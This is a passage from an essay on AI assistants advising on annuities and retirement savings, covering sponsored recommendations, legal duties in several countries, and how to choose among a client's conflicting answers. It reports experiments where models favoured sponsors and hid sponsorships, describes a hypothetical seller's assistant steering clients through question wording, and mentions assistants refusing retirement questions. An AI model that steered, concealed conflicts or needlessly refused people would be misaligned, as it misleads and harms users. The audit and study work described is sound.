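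Users can also connect Claude to outside services, including Intuit's Credit Karma, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Turns Claude Into a Front Door for Daily Apps* reports. Credit Karma earns money when people take out cards and loans it suggests. A user who connects it has arguably asked for its suggestions, so a promise about unrequested placements may not cover them.

There appears to be no public evidence that a general-purpose assistant has earned a commission on an annuity or changed an answer to please an advertiser. But Zhi and colleagues suggest that companies might sell priority in recommendations, as search engines do. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) warns that a chatbot could put an advertiser ahead of the user without the user knowing, and argues that an assistant with a conflict should disclose it, remove it or decline to advise.

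### What happens when a model has a sponsor

Experiments show that companies could easily get models to favour a sponsor. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants, with instructions that encouraged but did not require them to favour certain airlines. When a sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as an unsponsored one, 18 of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

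The models rarely lied about the flights. Some praised the sponsored flight more warmly or left out prices, and GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus usually did not mention the sponsorship. These models were already several releases old by late 2026. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a reproduction with twelve models, a short extra request from the user removed the preference for sponsored products in every model, except when the sponsored product was harmful.

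Chatbots can steer people towards sponsored products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book with either a search engine or a chatbot, after secretly marking a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot tried to persuade them, people chose sponsored books nearly three times as often as with ordinary search placement. Participants who got a sponsored book were not significantly more willing to swap it for a dollar, so the steering may have done them little harm. A poor choice of annuity could cost a client far more than a poor choice of e-book.

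### An annuity seller's assistant

An insurer's own assistant has an obvious conflict of interest. PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra's AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (2026) describes how some companies' assistants can ask to link a customer's bank account during a conversation. A seller could use this to learn how much a client has to spend.

Suppose the insurer selling an annuity that pays $7,000 a year for $100,000 runs such an assistant. It asks our client, "What are the chances that you will live to 85 or beyond?" The client says 55%, the average answer to the live-to question. The assistant calculates that the payments are worth about $100,000 and replies that the price is fair based on the client's own estimate. It adds that the annuity would let the client spend an extra $583 a month for life.

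Every statement is true. But if the assistant had asked about dying by 85, the average answer would have made the payments look worth only about $80,000, and if it had described the annuity as an investment, the annuity would have sounded like a gamble.

The spending description would probably account for most of the extra sales, though real buyers would react less than the people in Brown's survey did. The live-to question might even reduce sales, because asking British adults anything about their lifespan made them less keen on annuities. A company that tries several scripts and keeps the one that sells the most, or trains its assistant on completed purchases, could end up keeping the description and dropping the question without planning to or knowing why that sells more.

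On a narrow definition, deception means intentionally causing a false belief, so whether this is deception depends on what the client ends up believing. Official mortality figures imply a 48% chance that a 65-year-old man will reach 85, so 55% is not far off. In Luttmer's game, clear displays of what people could spend led more players to the right choice, so the spending description may even help the client, and an honest assistant might use the same sentence.

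The reply that the price is fair "on your own estimate" is harder to defend. The official figures value the payments at about $93,500. If the seller knows this, and knows that another wording would have produced a much lower estimate, it is using the client's answer to suggest that the price is fair when it has reason to doubt that. This is deception under a wider definition that includes true statements chosen to mislead. If the seller knows neither fact, it hasn't deceived the client, though the client is just as misled. The method also counts as manipulation under the rough test, because the client would probably object on learning that the company chose the question to sell more annuities.

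It would help somewhat if AI systems that sell products did so openly. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes that merchants run separate agents that disclose whom they work for, and leave general assistants to compare products neutrally. But disclosure alone is a weak protection. Investors in the Bayreuth experiment followed the bank's chatbot just as readily when they knew the bank could profit.

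### What an outsider could detect

An AI assistant can steer a customer through the questions it asks, even when checking its statements would find nothing wrong. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, simulated this on a small scale. A model asked a simulated shopper one question about two products, and a separate program, which did not know which product had a sponsor, then recommended one. When the model was told to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's, the sponsored product's share of recommendations rose from 40% to 70% over 40 cases. A milder instruction, which mentioned the platform's interest but told the model to stay helpful, made no difference.

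A transcript alone is not enough to show whether a recommendation suits the shopper. In one example, a shopper says that comfort matters more than battery life in a pair of headphones, and the program recommends the more comfortable pair. That is right for someone who cares mostly about comfort, but wrong for someone who cares mostly about a third feature that the program never asked about and on which the other pair is better. Both shoppers would truthfully give the same answer, so an auditor would see no difference between their conversations. When an AI judge reviewed 20 of the steered conversations, it rated every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, but marked all 20 questions as failing to cover the real trade-off. Li's shoppers were simulated, but the result suggests that auditors should examine an assistant's questions as closely as its claims.

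Auditors could test an annuity seller's assistant by sending in scripted clients, as Mullainathan and colleagues did, and recording whether it asks about heirs, illness and other income before it recommends anything. The assistant might ask clients how likely they are to live to a certain age or how likely they are to die by it. Auditors could script a client to give the average answer to whichever question it asks, then count how often the wording alone decides the outcome. They would need many repetitions to rule out chance.

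A seller that always asked customers about living to a certain age, rather than dying by it, would have an innocent explanation, because people normally ask the question that way, as does the Health and Retirement Study. Better evidence would come from a company that sells both annuities and managed drawdown. If its assistant asked about living to 85 when an annuity paid the company more, and about dying by 85 when drawdown did, habit could not explain the difference. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for a company that sells only annuities, so they would need its records of which scripts it tested and why it kept the one it uses.

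## What duties an adviser owes and whether they reach an AI assistant

A human adviser who used a misleading script to sell annuities could lose a licence or end up in court, depending on the duty the adviser owed. Two advisers who make the same recommendation can owe different duties. The law places these duties on people and companies, so a program cannot owe them, but the company that builds or deploys an AI assistant might owe the client a duty when the assistant recommends an annuity.

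### One annuity under different standards

A suitability standard requires a recommendation to fit the client's circumstances, goals and willingness to take risk. A best-interest standard also requires the adviser to consider costs and alternatives, and not to put their own interests ahead of the client's. Fiduciary duty, usually the strictest of the three, is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty in the client's interest.

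Suppose an agent who represents a single insurer recommends that our client spend $100,000 on an annuity paying $7,000 a year. The client has no heirs and would keep the other $200,000 available for emergencies. The agent discloses the commission and the limited range of products. Another insurer sells an otherwise identical contract that pays $7,300 a year.

The recommendation is suitable because a lifetime income fits the client's needs. It probably meets a best-interest standard too. Such standards generally let agents recommend from a limited range if they disclose the limits, and nothing in this range was better. If the agent had been able to sell both contracts and had recommended the worse one for its commission, the recommendation would have failed the best-interest standard but still been suitable.

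A fiduciary asked to look after all of the client's savings would probably be in breach even on the original facts. A careful search would have found the other insurer, where an income of $7,000 costs about $95,900. The adviser should also have asked whether the client could delay claiming Social Security, which would provide extra income that rises with inflation.

Lawmakers do not use these labels consistently. The Department of Labor's *Retirement Security Rule* (2026) republishes an exemption that defines best interest as the care of a prudent expert plus a ban on putting the adviser's interests first, which is close to fiduciary duty. Investment advisers can narrow their fiduciary duty by agreement with a client who understands what they are giving up. The verdict on our agent therefore depends on which law applies, which in the United States depends on the product and where the client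 keeps the money.

### American pension law after March 2026

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs workplace pension plans. Mercer's *DOL revives narrower definition of fiduciary investment advice* (2026) explains that anyone paid to give a plan investment advice is a fiduciary, who must act prudently and solely in the members' interest and can be personally liable for failing to. Fiduciaries also need an exemption to accept pay that varies with their advice, such as a commission. The definition of advice therefore affects what kinds of pay annuity sellers can accept.

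The Labor Department wrote that definition in 1975 and has tried to widen it since 2010. It withdrew one proposal, and a federal appeals court struck down a 2016 version in 2018. The Retirement Security Rule of 2024 would have covered people who regularly made professional investment recommendations and presented them as tailored to the investor, according to Thomson Reuters' *DOL Removes 2024 Investment Advice Fiduciary Regulations to Implement Court Rulings* (2026). Industry groups sued, and two federal district courts in Texas suspended the rule in July 2024, before it took effect. The Department dropped its appeal in November 2025, and the courts annulled the rule on 12 and 17 March 2026.

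The 1975 test therefore still applies. It appears in the government's online code of regulations, under the eCFR's *Definition of "Fiduciary"*. A person without control over a plan's investments gives fiduciary advice only if they

1. advise on the value of securities or other property, or recommend buying or selling them,
2. do so on a regular basis,
3. do so under a mutual agreement or understanding, written or not,
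4. share the understanding that the advice will be a primary basis for investment decisions, and
5. tailor the advice to the particular needs of the plan or, where members choose their own investments, of the member.

All five parts of the test must hold, and the adviser must receive a fee or other compensation, directly or indirectly. A rollover moves money out of a workplace plan, often into an IRA or an annuity. The table applies the test to three assistants that might recommend a rollover to our client.

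| Condition | Free chatbot, asked once | Assistant inside the workplace plan | Insurer's sales assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation about investments | Yes, if it recommends selling the plan's funds | Yes, if it goes beyond general education | Doubtful for a rollover |
| Regular basis | No | Yes, if members consult it throughout the year | No, if it makes one sale |
| Mutual understanding | Unlikely | Depends on the contract | Unlikely |
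| Primary basis for decisions | Unlikely | Depends on the contract | Possible |
| Tailored to the person | Often | Yes, if it uses account data | Often |
| Compensation | None directly | Usually | Yes, from the sale |
| Is the company a fiduciary? | No | Probably, if the assistant makes recommendations | No |

The free chatbot fails the test mainly because a single conversation is not regular advice. In 2020 the Labor Department said a first rollover recommendation could count as regular advice if it began an ongoing relationship. Federal courts in Florida and Texas rejected that reading as inconsistent with the test, according to Groom Law Group (2026). In April 2026 the Department also agreed to reinstate a 2005 advisory opinion, as Samuels (2026) reports in *401(k) Advisers See Clarity for Now in Fiduciary Rule Rollbacks*. Under that opinion, a recommendation to take money out of a plan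 is generally not fiduciary advice, even when it comes with advice on investing the proceeds, unless the person making it is already a fiduciary of the plan.

A subscriber who links their accounts to ChatGPT and asks every month how to invest their 401(k) is a closer case, because the advice is regular and tailored and the subscription might count as compensation. Fiduciary status would probably depend on whether both sides understood the advice to be a primary basis for decisions. OpenAI's statement that the feature does not replace professional advice is evidence against such an understanding, but the regulation also recognises unwritten ones. The Department does consider more than job titles. In April 2026 it concluded that firms advising on shareholder votes can meet the test, according to Bloomberg Government's *Proxy Advisers Can Be Fiduciaries, Benefits Regulator Says* (2026).

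Employers and their suppliers may provide education without becoming fiduciaries, so a workplace assistant can avoid that status by providing only education. Explaining how drawdown works is education, while telling a member to annuitize half of the pot is advice. General information about annuitization is harder to classify. Mercer notes that the Department said in 2024 it would treat such information as education, but has not clarified whether it still holds that view under the 1975 test.

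If the workplace assistant makes its provider a fiduciary, the provider has fewer ways to be paid than a firm with human advisers. The exemption that lets fiduciaries accept commissions excludes advice that a website's software generates without personal interaction with a human professional. ERISA has a separate exemption for computer models that an independent expert has certified, but it would be hard to certify an LLM that gives different advice on different days.

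Someone who gives investment advice and also has discretionary control over a plan's purchases and sales is a fiduciary even if the advice is not regular. A company could therefore become a fiduciary by letting its assistant move a member's money, although it would not have become one by letting the same assistant only answer questions.

The Department defends leaving out the insurer's assistant. Its assistant secretary, Daniel Aronowitz, said the 2024 rule wrongly covered brokers and insurance agents who had no "relationship of trust and confidence" with the client (Department of Labor, 2026). The Department has no current plans for a new rule. Tim Hauser, a senior official there until December 2025, told Samuels that the 1975 test dates from "a hugely different world". Few workers then had retirement savings of their own to roll over, so few faced one large decision on which a seller might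 advise only once.

### Securities law and annuity sales law

Outside workplace plans, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 is the main source of fiduciary duty. It covers anyone in the business of advising others, for compensation, about the value of securities or about buying or selling them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the Act, and clients who sue under it can recover little more than their fees. A plain lifetime annuity is an insurance contract, not a security, but advice to sell index funds to buy one is still advice about selling securities.

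The Act excludes the publisher of any genuine newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to investment newsletters because they gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice. A chatbot's reply to someone who has entered their age, savings and plans for their heirs is personal, so it fits the exclusion poorly. A developer could argue that it publishes the same program to everyone and that users tailor the advice themselves. Courts do not seem to have ruled on this argument for chatbots.

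Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) explains that the SEC and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, regard a regulated firm's obligations as unchanged when an LLM generates the advice. Apps that invest or trade for people may also have to register, depending on what they do. Morrison Foerster's *AI Compliance Tips for Investment Advisers* advises firms to check whether a tool's bias creates a conflict of interest that they would have to disclose to clients. That advice would apply to an assistant that kept recommending one company's funds, even if nobody had paid for the recommendations.

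Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, requires brokers who recommend a security to use reasonable care, disclose and manage conflicts, and not put their own interests first. The rule covers variable annuities, whose value depends on investment funds, but not fixed annuities. Regulation Best Interest and the states' own standards were still in force when a Texas court threw out the 2024 pension rule, according to InvestmentNews' *Texas court tosses Biden-era DOL fiduciary rule, handing win to industry groups* (2026).

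State insurance law governs most recommendations of a plain annuity. Nearly every state has adopted some version of a model regulation that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners revised in 2020. The regulation requires agents to act in the consumer's best interest, but it does not create a fiduciary duty or count commission as a material conflict of interest. An insurer that sells without an agent has the same obligations as an agent, so the rule probably covers an insurer's own AI assistant whenever it recommends an annuity. General educational tools do not count as recommendations, however, and an insurer might claim that its assistant is only an educational tool.

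Agents must try to learn the consumer's age, income, assets, time horizon, need for accessible money and risk tolerance, among other things. The list leaves out health and expected lifespan. An insurer's assistant could therefore collect everything on the list and still recommend an annuity to someone with cancer without asking about illness.

The model regulation also releases the agent from responsibility if a recommendation was based on materially inaccurate information from the consumer. That exception makes sense when a consumer hides a debt, but it is less clearly justified when a consumer rates their risk tolerance at 7 and would have said 4 a month later, because an insurer could call the 7 inaccurate even though the consumer answered honestly.

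### Britain's line between guidance and advice

In Britain, guidance sets out facts and options without recommending one. It might explain that an annuity pays an income for life and that drawdown can leave money for heirs. Regulated advice includes a personal recommendation, such as telling a client to buy a particular insurer's annuity. Firms that give regulated advice need FCA authorisation, and their clients can complain to an ombudsman and may be able to claim compensation.

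Targeted support, a regime that began in 2026, falls in between. An authorised firm can make a suggestion designed for a group of people in similar circumstances, without examining each person's finances in full. It might suggest a lower withdrawal rate to retirees who are emptying their pots quickly. Marianna Hunt of the fund manager Fidelity International expects the regime to let firms offer clearer nudges, according to Investment International.

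The FCA regards general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit and tools built to give financial advice as probably inside it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Gareth Fatchett, a lawyer, disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), though he accepts that there are legal complications. One complication supports his view. The legal definition of advice is broader for firms without FCA authorisation, and can cover an opinion on the merits of a particular investment even if it is not tailored to the listener. A chatbot that recommends a named fund could meet that definition, but one that only compares annuities with drawdown probably would not.

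The FCA's *The Mills Review* (July 2026) examined AI in consumer finance. Its first recommendation gives the FCA three to six months to study how people use general-purpose models for pensions, investments and debt, according to Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services*. Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that the review found the regulatory boundary broadly sound and that most of the strain on it comes from general-purpose AI. Sheldon Mills, who wrote the review, has said that a chatbot's continuous, adaptive recommendations may start to look like regulated advice, according to PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice*.

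The law seems unlikely to change soon. Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said in October that the regulator would not push for legislation on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). The FCA has instead asked AI providers for clear and consistent disclaimers, according to Grice's *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (2026).

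Many users misunderstand what protection they have. In an FCA survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who invested or were thinking of it, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. In a larger survey, only 40% of consumers correctly said that they would have no formal route to redress after following a general-purpose tool's investment advice. A disclaimer could correct these beliefs but would not give users a route to redress.

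### Can an unstable answer meet Europe's rule?

EU law is unusually explicit about the quality of the information advisers collect from clients. Article 54 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565 requires investment firms to take reasonable steps to ensure that this information is reliable. They must ask questions that clients are likely to understand and that accurately capture clients' objectives and needs. They must also identify and actively mitigate the limitations of tools such as risk questionnaires, and take appropriate steps to check that the information is consistent, for example by looking for obvious inaccuracies. A firm that cannot obtain the information it needs must not make a recommendation. Automation does not reduce the firm's responsibility, so a bank that gave investment advice through an AI assistant would have to meet all of the article's requirements itself.

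If the consistency requirement is read narrowly, a firm can meet it most easily by asking each question only once. Suppose the assistant asks our client to rate their risk tolerance, records a 7 and builds a portfolio on it. The file contains no inconsistency. If the assistant had asked again in different words and received a 4, the firm would have had to resolve the discrepancy.

The duty to identify and mitigate a tool's limitations makes that reading hard to defend. Bakshi and colleagues found that 41% of people in the American households they studied chose a different risk statement two years later, so a firm can hardly claim that a single answer to one question has no known limitations. In its guidelines, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) also tells firms to balance clients' self-assessments with objective criteria, and not to encourage clients to update their profile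 just to make a product appear suitable.

Article 54 requires only reasonable steps, so a firm can probably satisfy it even if a client's answer is unstable. A firm that used the 7 as one piece of evidence, alongside the client's income, savings and past behaviour, would have a good defence, while a firm whose assistant moved the stock share by 30 points because of one changed answer would have a weaker one. There is room for argument because the article does not define how consistent an answer must be.

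The EU regulates annuities as insurance, but its suitability rules for insurance-based investments exclude pension products whose main purpose is to provide retirement income. The strictest European rule on unreliable answers may therefore apply when an assistant divides a client's savings between stocks and bonds, but not when it recommends irrevocably spending them on a lifetime annuity.

### Whether duties change what clients buy

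The best evidence on stricter duties comes from human brokers' sales of variable annuities in the United States, which Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) studied in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*. Insurers typically paid brokers more for selling worse contracts, which had higher expenses and drew more complaints. Sales were about five times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'.

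The Labor Department's earlier rule, which the appeals court struck down in 2018, would have made these brokers fiduciaries when they dealt with retirement accounts. After the Department proposed it, sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52%, and insurers made cheaper ones more available. Egan and colleagues estimate that investors were better off overall. Other changes in the market could have contributed, but sales also became more sensitive to expenses, which a general loss of interest in annuities would not explain.

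In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2019) compared individual sales of deferred annuities in states where courts hold that brokers owe clients a fiduciary duty with sales in states where courts do not. They found that the duty raised buyers' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year, which is worth about $3,900 after ten years on $100,000 growing at 5%. They also found signs that the duty restrained bad advice directly, rather than only raising costs until some firms left the market.

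Both studies measured the quality of the contracts people bought, but neither could show whether the buyers should have bought an annuity at all, which is the harder question for our client. In both studies, the sellers' pay depended on the sale, so the results are a fair guide to an insurer's assistant trained on completed purchases but a poor one to a general-purpose assistant that earns nothing from its advice. Recommending 4% withdrawals to nearly everyone is a failure of care that removing a commission would not correct.

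Writing the duty into a prompt doesn't help much either. When Bakshi and colleagues required models to act in the client's best interest, the swing barely changed. A company with a legal duty would have money at stake, as brokers and insurers did in the annuity studies, and so would have a reason to test its assistant and fix any problems it found.

### The argument for fiduciary duties

Supporters of extending fiduciary duty to AI assistants can argue as follows.

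1. If people rely on someone better informed for a decision that they cannot easily check, the law should require that party to act in their interest.
2. People who ask an AI assistant about annuities rely on it in this way.
3. The company behind the assistant may gain from a choice that is worse for them.
4. Disclosure and competition do not protect them well enough.
5. A fiduciary duty would improve the advice by more than it would cost.

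The company should therefore owe them a fiduciary duty.

The reliance principle is the least controversial step because it already explains the duties of lawyers and trustees. Its opponents mostly argue that it doesn't apply to sales. A car buyer knows that the salesperson is not on their side, and Aronowitz's point about trust and confidence implies much the same about insurance agents.

Evidence on how far people rely on AI assistants is mixed. Few American adults in Verasight's survey had acted on what they learned from AI, which suggests that most users treat it as one source among several. But people who do act on a chatbot's answer about an annuity cannot easily check it, and the British surveys suggest that many users overestimate their protection. An assistant that asks about health and heirs before recommending anything will also seem more like an adviser than a salesperson, even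 if an insurer owns it.

The insurer has clear conflicts of interest, while those of general-purpose assistants, some of which carry advertising or link to financial services, are mostly potential. Another argument is fairness to competitors. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* points out that a general-purpose AI service may narrow people's options or recommend a course of action without a regulated firm's obligations. A bank therefore bears costs that OpenAI does not, even when its assistant gives the same answer as ChatGPT.

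The claim that disclosure is not enough has good support. Disclosure did not protect investors in the Bayreuth experiment, and it would be hard to enforce against the kind of steering by questions that Li simulated. Competition is also weak protection, because few annuity buyers who choose badly ever find out.

Most of the disagreement is about whether the benefits of strict duties outweigh the drawbacks. Industry groups argue that they take advice away from people with small accounts. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group that opposed the 2024 rule, cites a 2017 Deloitte estimate that the holders of more than 10 million smaller retirement accounts lost access to their preferred financial professionals after the 2016 rule. Those accounts held over $900 billion, or roughly $90,000 each on average. The concern is reasonable, but losing a preferred professional is not the same as losing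 all advice, and Egan and colleagues' results suggest that investors gained overall.

The equivalent risk for AI is that a developer facing lawsuits would have its assistant refuse retirement questions. According to Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026), Brian Daly of the SEC said in February 2026 that worries about liability were already slowing the use of AI in investment management, but he thought they could be overcome. Refusal would hurt people who have no other adviser. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's advice would bring most working-age savers closer to the textbook plan than their own behaviour does, so losing that advice could hurt them more than its faults do.

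Cost is a weaker objection to a duty of care for software than for people, because an assistant can ask about income, health, heirs and debts in a few more messages, while a human planner may need several paid hours. The same is not true of legal risk, because a model may repeat one bad habit in every conversation, whereas a careless planner harms dozens of clients. If an assistant steered 10,000 retirees to an annuity that paid $300 a year too little, together they would lose $3 million a year.

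It is also not always clear who would pay. The question is fairly simple if a bank or pension provider deploys the assistant, because regulators in Britain and the EU already hold firms responsible for the automated services they use, and the FCA applies this to AI from outside suppliers. With a general-purpose assistant, the developer is the obvious defendant, but the advice may also depend on a connected service, random variation between replies, or the client's phrasing. The developer would argue that the client supplied the wrong facts, as an insurer can under the state annuity rules, and a client who had not kept the conversation would struggle to prove otherwise.

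The fiduciary duty of loyalty would cost little for a developer that accepts no payment for recommending products, and a breach would leave evidence in contracts and instructions to the model. The duty of care would cost more, because the company would have to find out enough about each person and then defend its judgement. There is a reasonable case for requiring loyalty from every assistant that discusses people's savings, and for also requiring care once an assistant recommends a specific purchase that the client cannot undo. Under that rule, our client would have a claim against the company whose assistant recommended the $7,000 annuity without looking for the $7,300 one, but not against a company whose chatbot had only explained what an annuity is.

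## Which answer counts when a person's answers conflict

Laws can require an adviser to act in a client's interest, but they don't settle what that interest is when the client's answers conflict. Martin and Neil are hypothetical twin brothers aged 65, with the same health, the same $300,000 in savings and the same values. Each wants a secure income and would like to leave something to his children. An insurer offers each brother $7,000 a year for life in exchange for $100,000.

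An assistant asks Martin for his chance of living to 85. He says 55% and buys the annuity. The assistant asks Neil for his chance of dying by 85. He says 68%, which implies a 32% chance of being alive, and he keeps the $100,000 in cash. The 55% and 68% are the average answers from the first study by Payne and colleagues. A week later, while Martin can still cancel and Neil can still buy, a human adviser looks at both files.

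Few real twins would choose differently because of this question's wording alone, since Robinson and Comerford found no clear difference in annuity choices between the two wordings. How the product is described has a much larger effect, as Brown's survey showed, but the adviser faces the same puzzle in either case.

### What a life table can settle

The brothers disagree about a matter of fact. Official figures give a 65-year-old man a 48% chance of reaching 85, so Martin's answer is a little high and Neil's is much too low. The adviser can show both men the figure and adjust it for what they know about their health. Correcting their beliefs changes what each man thinks the annuity is worth but leaves the decision to him.

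Facts can affect how much Neil should leave to his children. He might want to leave less if he learned that his daughter had paid off her mortgage. But once he has the facts, an adviser cannot look up how much weight he should give to her comfort against his own income at 90.

If the brothers differed only in their beliefs about lifespan, the same table would lead them to the same choice. But the question may also have changed what they want. In the British experiment, the die-by wording led people to rank bequests higher, though Robinson and Comerford treat that result as exploratory, and the share ranking a bequest first rose only from 3% to 5%. Neil might accept the 48% and still prefer cash because the question made him think about what he would leave behind.

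Risk tolerance depends partly on the client's preferences and partly on their circumstances. Bakshi and colleagues distinguish willingness to take risk, which is for the client to state, from the capacity to take it, which depends on age, income and wealth. An adviser can calculate that a client with half of $300,000 in stocks would lose $45,000 if the stock market fell 30%, and can check whether Social Security would still cover the bills. The client decides how much worry about such a loss to accept. But willingness can rest on a mistaken belief. Someone who refuses all stocks because they think a broad index fund could easily fall to zero may answer differently after learning otherwise.

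### Better off, but judged when?

The simplest policy is to respect what each brother chose, so Martin keeps the annuity and Neil keeps the cash. The adviser then doesn't have to claim to know better than the client, who has to live with the result. But the policy gives no guidance if one person has given both answers. It also lets whoever wrote the question influence the outcome and then defend it as the client's choice, which would benefit an insurer.

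In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein propose that choice architects should aim to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) applies this standard to different cases. The standard is easy to apply to Luke, who wants to take his heart medication but sometimes forgets, and is glad when his doctor sends reminders. It also works for Ted, a smoker who wanted to quit and is glad that the gruesome pictures on the packet finally made him do it.

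The cases of Mary and Thomas are harder. Mary was automatically enrolled in a cheap, limited health plan, and she likes it. If she had been enrolled in an expensive, comprehensive plan, she would have liked that one. Thomas has an operation because his doctor emphasises what he could lose by refusing it. If the doctor had emphasised what he could lose by having it, he would have refused. He would be content either way.

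Like Thomas, Martin and Neil will probably each say they chose well. Sunstein accepts that the standard does not give a single answer in such cases, though it still rules out outcomes that people turn out to dislike. To choose among the rest, he suggests looking directly at people's welfare or at what informed, active choosers usually select. Neither helps much with an annuity, because whether Martin is better off depends on when he dies, and informed people with different families reasonably choose differently.

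In a reply with the same title, *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sugden (2017) argues that a person's judgement after choosing also depends on the context, so it can't determine which context he should have chosen in. Suppose Thomas has agreed to the operation and, shortly before it, reads a medical website that presents the risks the opposite way. He may now wish he had refused. Martin could likewise regret buying an annuity if, a day after his right to cancel expires, he reads a newspaper article about annuities that "die with you". A month later he might meet a neighbour who has run out of savings, and be glad he bought it.

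The standard would be easier to apply if Neil said he was likely to spend the cash too fast. An annuity would then help him do what he already wants, as the pictures helped Ted. It is unclear how many people see themselves this way. Sunstein asked about 200 people online, and 70% agreed that they had some problem with self-control. Sugden points out that the question opened with the statement that many people believe they have one, which is itself a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools that restrict them, and cites a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, who locked about 3,000 accounts a week with a "panic button".

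### Choices that hold under every wording

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that advisers and policymakers rely on the part of people's choices that is consistent. They describe a choice situation as a set of options, X, together with a condition, d, such as the wording, the order or the default. The condition may affect what the person does, but has no bearing on how good the options are. Option x is better than option y only if

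y ∉ C(X, d) for every situation (X, d) in which both x and y are available

where C(X, d) is whatever the person would choose in that situation. In other words, the person never chooses y when they could have x.

The rule concerns one person's choices, so to apply it to the twins we have to assume that each would have chosen as his brother did if the assistant had asked him his brother's question. Under the rule, neither the annuity nor cash is then better than the other. Bernheim and Rangel would have the adviser "live with whatever ambiguity remains".

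The rule still excludes many options. If another insurer offers $7,300 a year on the same terms, neither brother would choose $7,000 under any wording. The rule can also narrow down an amount. Suppose a client would annuitize $150,000 after the live-to question and $50,000 after the die-by question, and under each wording likes an amount less the further it is from that figure. Under both wordings, annuitizing $20,000 is then worse than $50,000, and $200,000 is worse than $150,000. Every amount from $50,000 to $150,000 remains acceptable, and the rule gives no reason to prefer the midpoint of $100,000.

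Bernheim and Rangel prove that these comparisons never form a cycle, so an adviser who follows them cannot lead a client through a series of improvements back to the starting point. They also prove that any rule that eliminates more options must sometimes overrule what the person chose.

To go further, an adviser has to disregard some choices. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude those in which people misunderstood what was on offer. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road. These visitors don't want to be hit by a car, so an analyst should ignore that choice and study what they do when they notice the traffic. The same reasoning applies to Neil, who turned down the annuity believing he had a 32% chance of reaching 85. Strictly, it applies to Martin too, although his error was smaller. Both should choose again after seeing the 48%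 figure. If they still disagree, this misunderstanding is no longer a reason to disregard either choice.

The adviser might then ask a brother which of his two answers he really meant. Bernheim and Rangel doubt that his reply would settle the conflict, because it is another choice made under another set of conditions, and treating it as final is arbitrary. Someone could always ask him for a further choice about that one, without end.

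### Is there a true preference underneath?

Many economists hope to work out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this assumes a perfectly rational person trapped inside a shell of psychological quirks. They discuss an experiment in which students who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. People feel losses more keenly than gains, which can explain the gap but doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

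They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory holding every published fact, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe is more likely to take the cream cake if it is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner might be too, since better reasoning does not determine how much anyone wants cake. Similarly, even if Neil knew every mortality table by heart, he might still want to leave more to his children whenever someone mentioned his death. On this view, there is no hidden answer for the adviser to uncover.

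Infante and colleagues do accept that some choices are plain mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for energy when suppliers sell an identical product under complicated tariffs. Choosing the $7,000 annuity over the $7,300 one is the same kind of mistake, but the choice between an annuity and cash is more like the mug example.

One reply is that correcting preferences doesn't require an inner rational person. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases its defence on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person reasons. A consistent set of preferences can then be a goal even if nobody already has it in their head. This answers the psychological objection, but the adviser still has a practical problem, because Martin and Neil could become consistent either by both buying the annuity or by both keeping the cash.

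*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to two principles. The first is that what is good for a person cannot depend on the context in which they choose, and the second, consumer sovereignty, is that the person's own choice decides what is good for them. The first principle requires the same verdict for both twins, while consumer sovereignty allows the annuity for Martin and cash for Neil. The first principle is more convincing for their chances of reaching 85, because the wording of a question doesn't change how long anyone lives. Consumer sovereignty is more convincing for bequests, because nobody has a better claim than Neil to decide what his children's inheritance is worth to him.

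### The argument for correcting an unstable answer

Some advisers would go beyond correcting factual errors. Kelley's formula, for example, replaces a client's stated attitude to risk with an estimate based partly on what similar people say. The argument for doing so has four premises.

1. The client's answer is partly noise.
2. The adviser has a better estimate of the client's attitude than the answer alone provides.
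3. The client would endorse the correction.
4. The stakes are high.

The adviser should therefore act on the corrected estimate.

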